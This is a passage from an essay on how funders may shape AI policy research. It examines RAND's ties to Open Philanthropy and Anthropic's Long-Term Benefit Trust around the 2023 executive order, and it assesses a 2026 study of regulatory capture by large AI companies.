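This is a good argument for letting donors fund unfashionable work, but not for treating that work as a balanced account of AI's dangers, especially when one funder supports many of the groups that officials consult.

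### How could anyone test it?

Evidence on sponsors' influence is better developed in health research than in AI policy. *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (National Academies, 2023) describes a workshop where speakers discussed industry bias in nutrition science and corporate disinformation about product harms. These comparisons are useful, but others can try to repeat a drug trial's result, whereas a think tank's advice on licensing AI models depends much more on judgement.

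Disclosure is the usual remedy for conflicts of interest. Sunita Sah, who studies these conflicts, told the workshop that disclosure can improve advice, but only where the adviser's profession expects clients or the public to come first. In medicine, where doctors are expected to put patients first, bias falls when doctors disclose a conflict. According to the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Sah thinks disclosure works by reminding advisers to do the right thing, and that simply reminding them of the conflict has the same effect.

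Sah's finding is about the quality of medical advisers' advice, not about AI, think tanks or how far readers trust advice. Still, it suggests that disclosure would help more at an institute whose staff think they work for the public than at one whose staff think they work for a cause. RAND tells prospective clients that it tries to understand what "our sponsors are eager to learn about", which leaves some doubt about whether it puts the public or its sponsors first.

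A fair test of whether funding influences AI policy research would compare studies of the same question by think tanks with different funders. The dispute between CEPS and the Center for Data Innovation over the cost of the EU AI Act comes close, but it can't show how company money affects findings because technology companies funded both.

Even if a large comparison found that think tanks with company funding usually opposed regulation, it would not show why. The money might have changed their views, or the companies might have chosen to fund them because they already held those views. To tell which happened, researchers would need to follow the same people before and after their funding changed.

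### RAND, Anthropic and the executive order

RAND's part in Biden's 2023 executive order shows how hard it is to settle whether a funded think tank is neutral. RAND staff contributed to the section that required developers of powerful models to report to the government. Critics objected to RAND's connections to effective altruism and Anthropic.

According to VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, Politico's December 2023 report on the order highlighted RAND's money from Open Philanthropy and Matheny's and Jeff Alstott's standing among effective altruists. VentureBeat added that Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, was married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. In VentureBeat's later article *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security*, an anonymous biosecurity researcher calls the movement's funders "an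 epic infiltration" of policy circles.

Belonging to a movement is not a conflict of interest in the usual sense, and many think tank researchers are committed Christians, socialists or libertarians. Movement membership matters here because the donor, the adviser and the adviser's institute shared a view of AI before the government asked any of them for help. Matheny and the funder were both interested in AI risk before Anthropic was founded.

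His connection to Anthropic was more direct. On 19 September 2023 the company named him one of the first five members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body whose members have no financial interest in the company but can elect and remove some of its directors, and would choose a majority of the board within four years. The trust's duty is to ensure that Anthropic balances stockholders' interests against the public's.

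Matheny therefore had no money at stake. But for at least the last six weeks before Biden signed the order on 30 October, he was helping to oversee an AI developer while the institute he headed was helping to write rules for such companies. A rule about financial interests alone would not have covered this, but RAND's *Research Integrity* commits the organisation to avoiding "both the appearance and reality of financial and other conflicts of interest".

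Matheny left the Trust in December 2023 "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work, according to an Anthropic notice that a commenter copied under the LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. That was a sensible reason, but it applied equally in October.

The following September, Ted Cruz wrote to RAND and described Matheny as still a trustee, nine months after Matheny had left. Cruz raised some fair questions in the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, but this was a serious error. He also called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", although most of its money came from Facebook shares. He cited Tasha McCauley, a RAND adjunct who had sat on OpenAI's board, as another example. Her case is weak evidence of a tie that would make RAND friendly to OpenAI, because she left the board in November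 2023, when Sam Altman returned after the board had dismissed him.

The letter makes a stronger case about people and pay. Matheny was also on the board of the Horizon Institute, which shared a major funder with RAND and had placed fellows there. Cruz asked RAND to list everyone who had worked on the executive order, and everyone whom another organisation had paid for work at RAND since January 2021. A precise answer would do more to settle the matter than any general statement about independence.

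RAND plays down its part in the order and says it does "not advocate for specific policies". That statement is hard to reconcile with its chief executive and a senior colleague urging Congress to license advanced AI. Nobody has shown that they did so to help Anthropic. The order gave the company a reporting duty, and the licences that RAND's leaders preferred could have either protected large developers from competition or stopped them from releasing a model.

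Other think tank leaders have since joined the Trust. Richard Fontaine became a trustee while running the Center for a New American Security, as Anthropic announced. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined in January 2026 while president of the Carnegie Endowment, which he planned to leave that July, according to Anthropic (2026). He also chaired the board of the Hewlett Foundation, one of CSET's larger donors. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair and a distinguished fellow at Brookings, joined in July, Anthropic reported.

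None of them may have a financial stake, and their experience is an obvious reason to ask them to serve. But Matheny gave up his seat because RAND worked on policy, while Fontaine and Cuéllar accepted theirs while running institutes that also work on AI policy. The question may become more pressing with Anthropic's planned public share sale, which Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects to put more pressure on this unusual arrangement.

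### Who benefits from which warning?

Critics on each side accuse the other of working for the big AI companies.

| | "Warnings of catastrophe serve AI companies" | "Talk of innovation serves AI companies" |
|---|---|---|
| How companies would gain | Expensive rules that smaller rivals can't meet | Fewer rules for everybody, including the largest |
| Evidence | Matheny's seat on the Trust, funders with a stake in Anthropic | Company executives on ITIF's board, company lobbying |
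| Awkward fact | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's safety bill | Anthropic paid a group that wants stronger rules |

Cruz made the first accusation when he wrote that the executive order would "protect powerful and established AI companies". The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021) made the other, about the Center for Data Innovation's €31 billion estimate. It pointed out that the board of the center's parent, ITIF, included people from Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and Google, most of whom were in charge of government relations. Company staff were overseeing a think tank, which is nearly the reverse of Matheny's case, where a think tank's head oversaw a company. There is no evidence in either case that anybody altered a finding.

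The companies' behaviour is a better guide than the think tanks' connections. In May 2023 Altman signed the statement on extinction and also threatened to take OpenAI out of Europe over the AI Act. A company can gain prestige by warning that its technology is dangerous and still fight the rules that would follow from that warning. Since then most large developers have spent their money and effort pushing for lighter regulation, which strengthens the accusation about innovation. The accusation about catastrophe fits Anthropic better than the rest, but anyone making it still has to explain why a company would ask for duties that would apply to itself.

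*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, offers the most systematic evidence on company influence. Regulatory capture means that officials consistently adopt the policies preferred by the companies they regulate. The paper lists 27 patterns of it, from lobbying and political donations to intimidating whistleblowers, and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Two of the patterns, paying for research and "speculative studies" that ignore scientific practice, could apply to think tanks.

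Half of the articles, 49, also contained an argument that could justify capture. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 articles, and that it is red tape, in 15. None of the 11 recurring arguments was that AI could cause a catastrophe, although many of the articles date from the months around the Bletchley summit. This only weakly supports the critics of innovation talk, because people looking for excuses for weak regulation will naturally find arguments against regulation, and because in a news story a company that used fear to win favourable rules would look like a company asking to be regulated.

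The counts depend heavily on judgement. Two people labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same patterns for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled differences by discussion and dropped labels they could not agree on. One pattern, "government adopting industry framing", covers officials who repeat the industry's position, though an official might do so because they agree with it. The study cannot rule out agreement without influence, which is also the problem in the disputes over donors. Birhane and colleagues do not claim that the patterns caused any regulatory outcome.

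The choice of articles matters too. University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes all 100 as stories published around major AI events, but 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum because the articles concerned regulation and capture. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of those 25 and in only 3 percent of the other 75, which were Reuters reports sampled around three AI summits and the final EU talks. Nearly a third of the total of 249 comes from the 25 hand-picked articles.

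News articles also tend to miss the quieter forms of influence. Two of 75 Reuters stories mentioned lobbying, although members of the European Parliament have recorded hundreds of meetings on AI with companies and trade associations. Reporters are even less likely to cover a foundation's choice of which scholar to fund, or a study that no donor wanted. Coverage also depends on whom reporters quote. Birhane and colleagues cite earlier research which found that 67 percent of the people the New York Times quoted on AI spoke for technology companies, and 6 percent for civil society.
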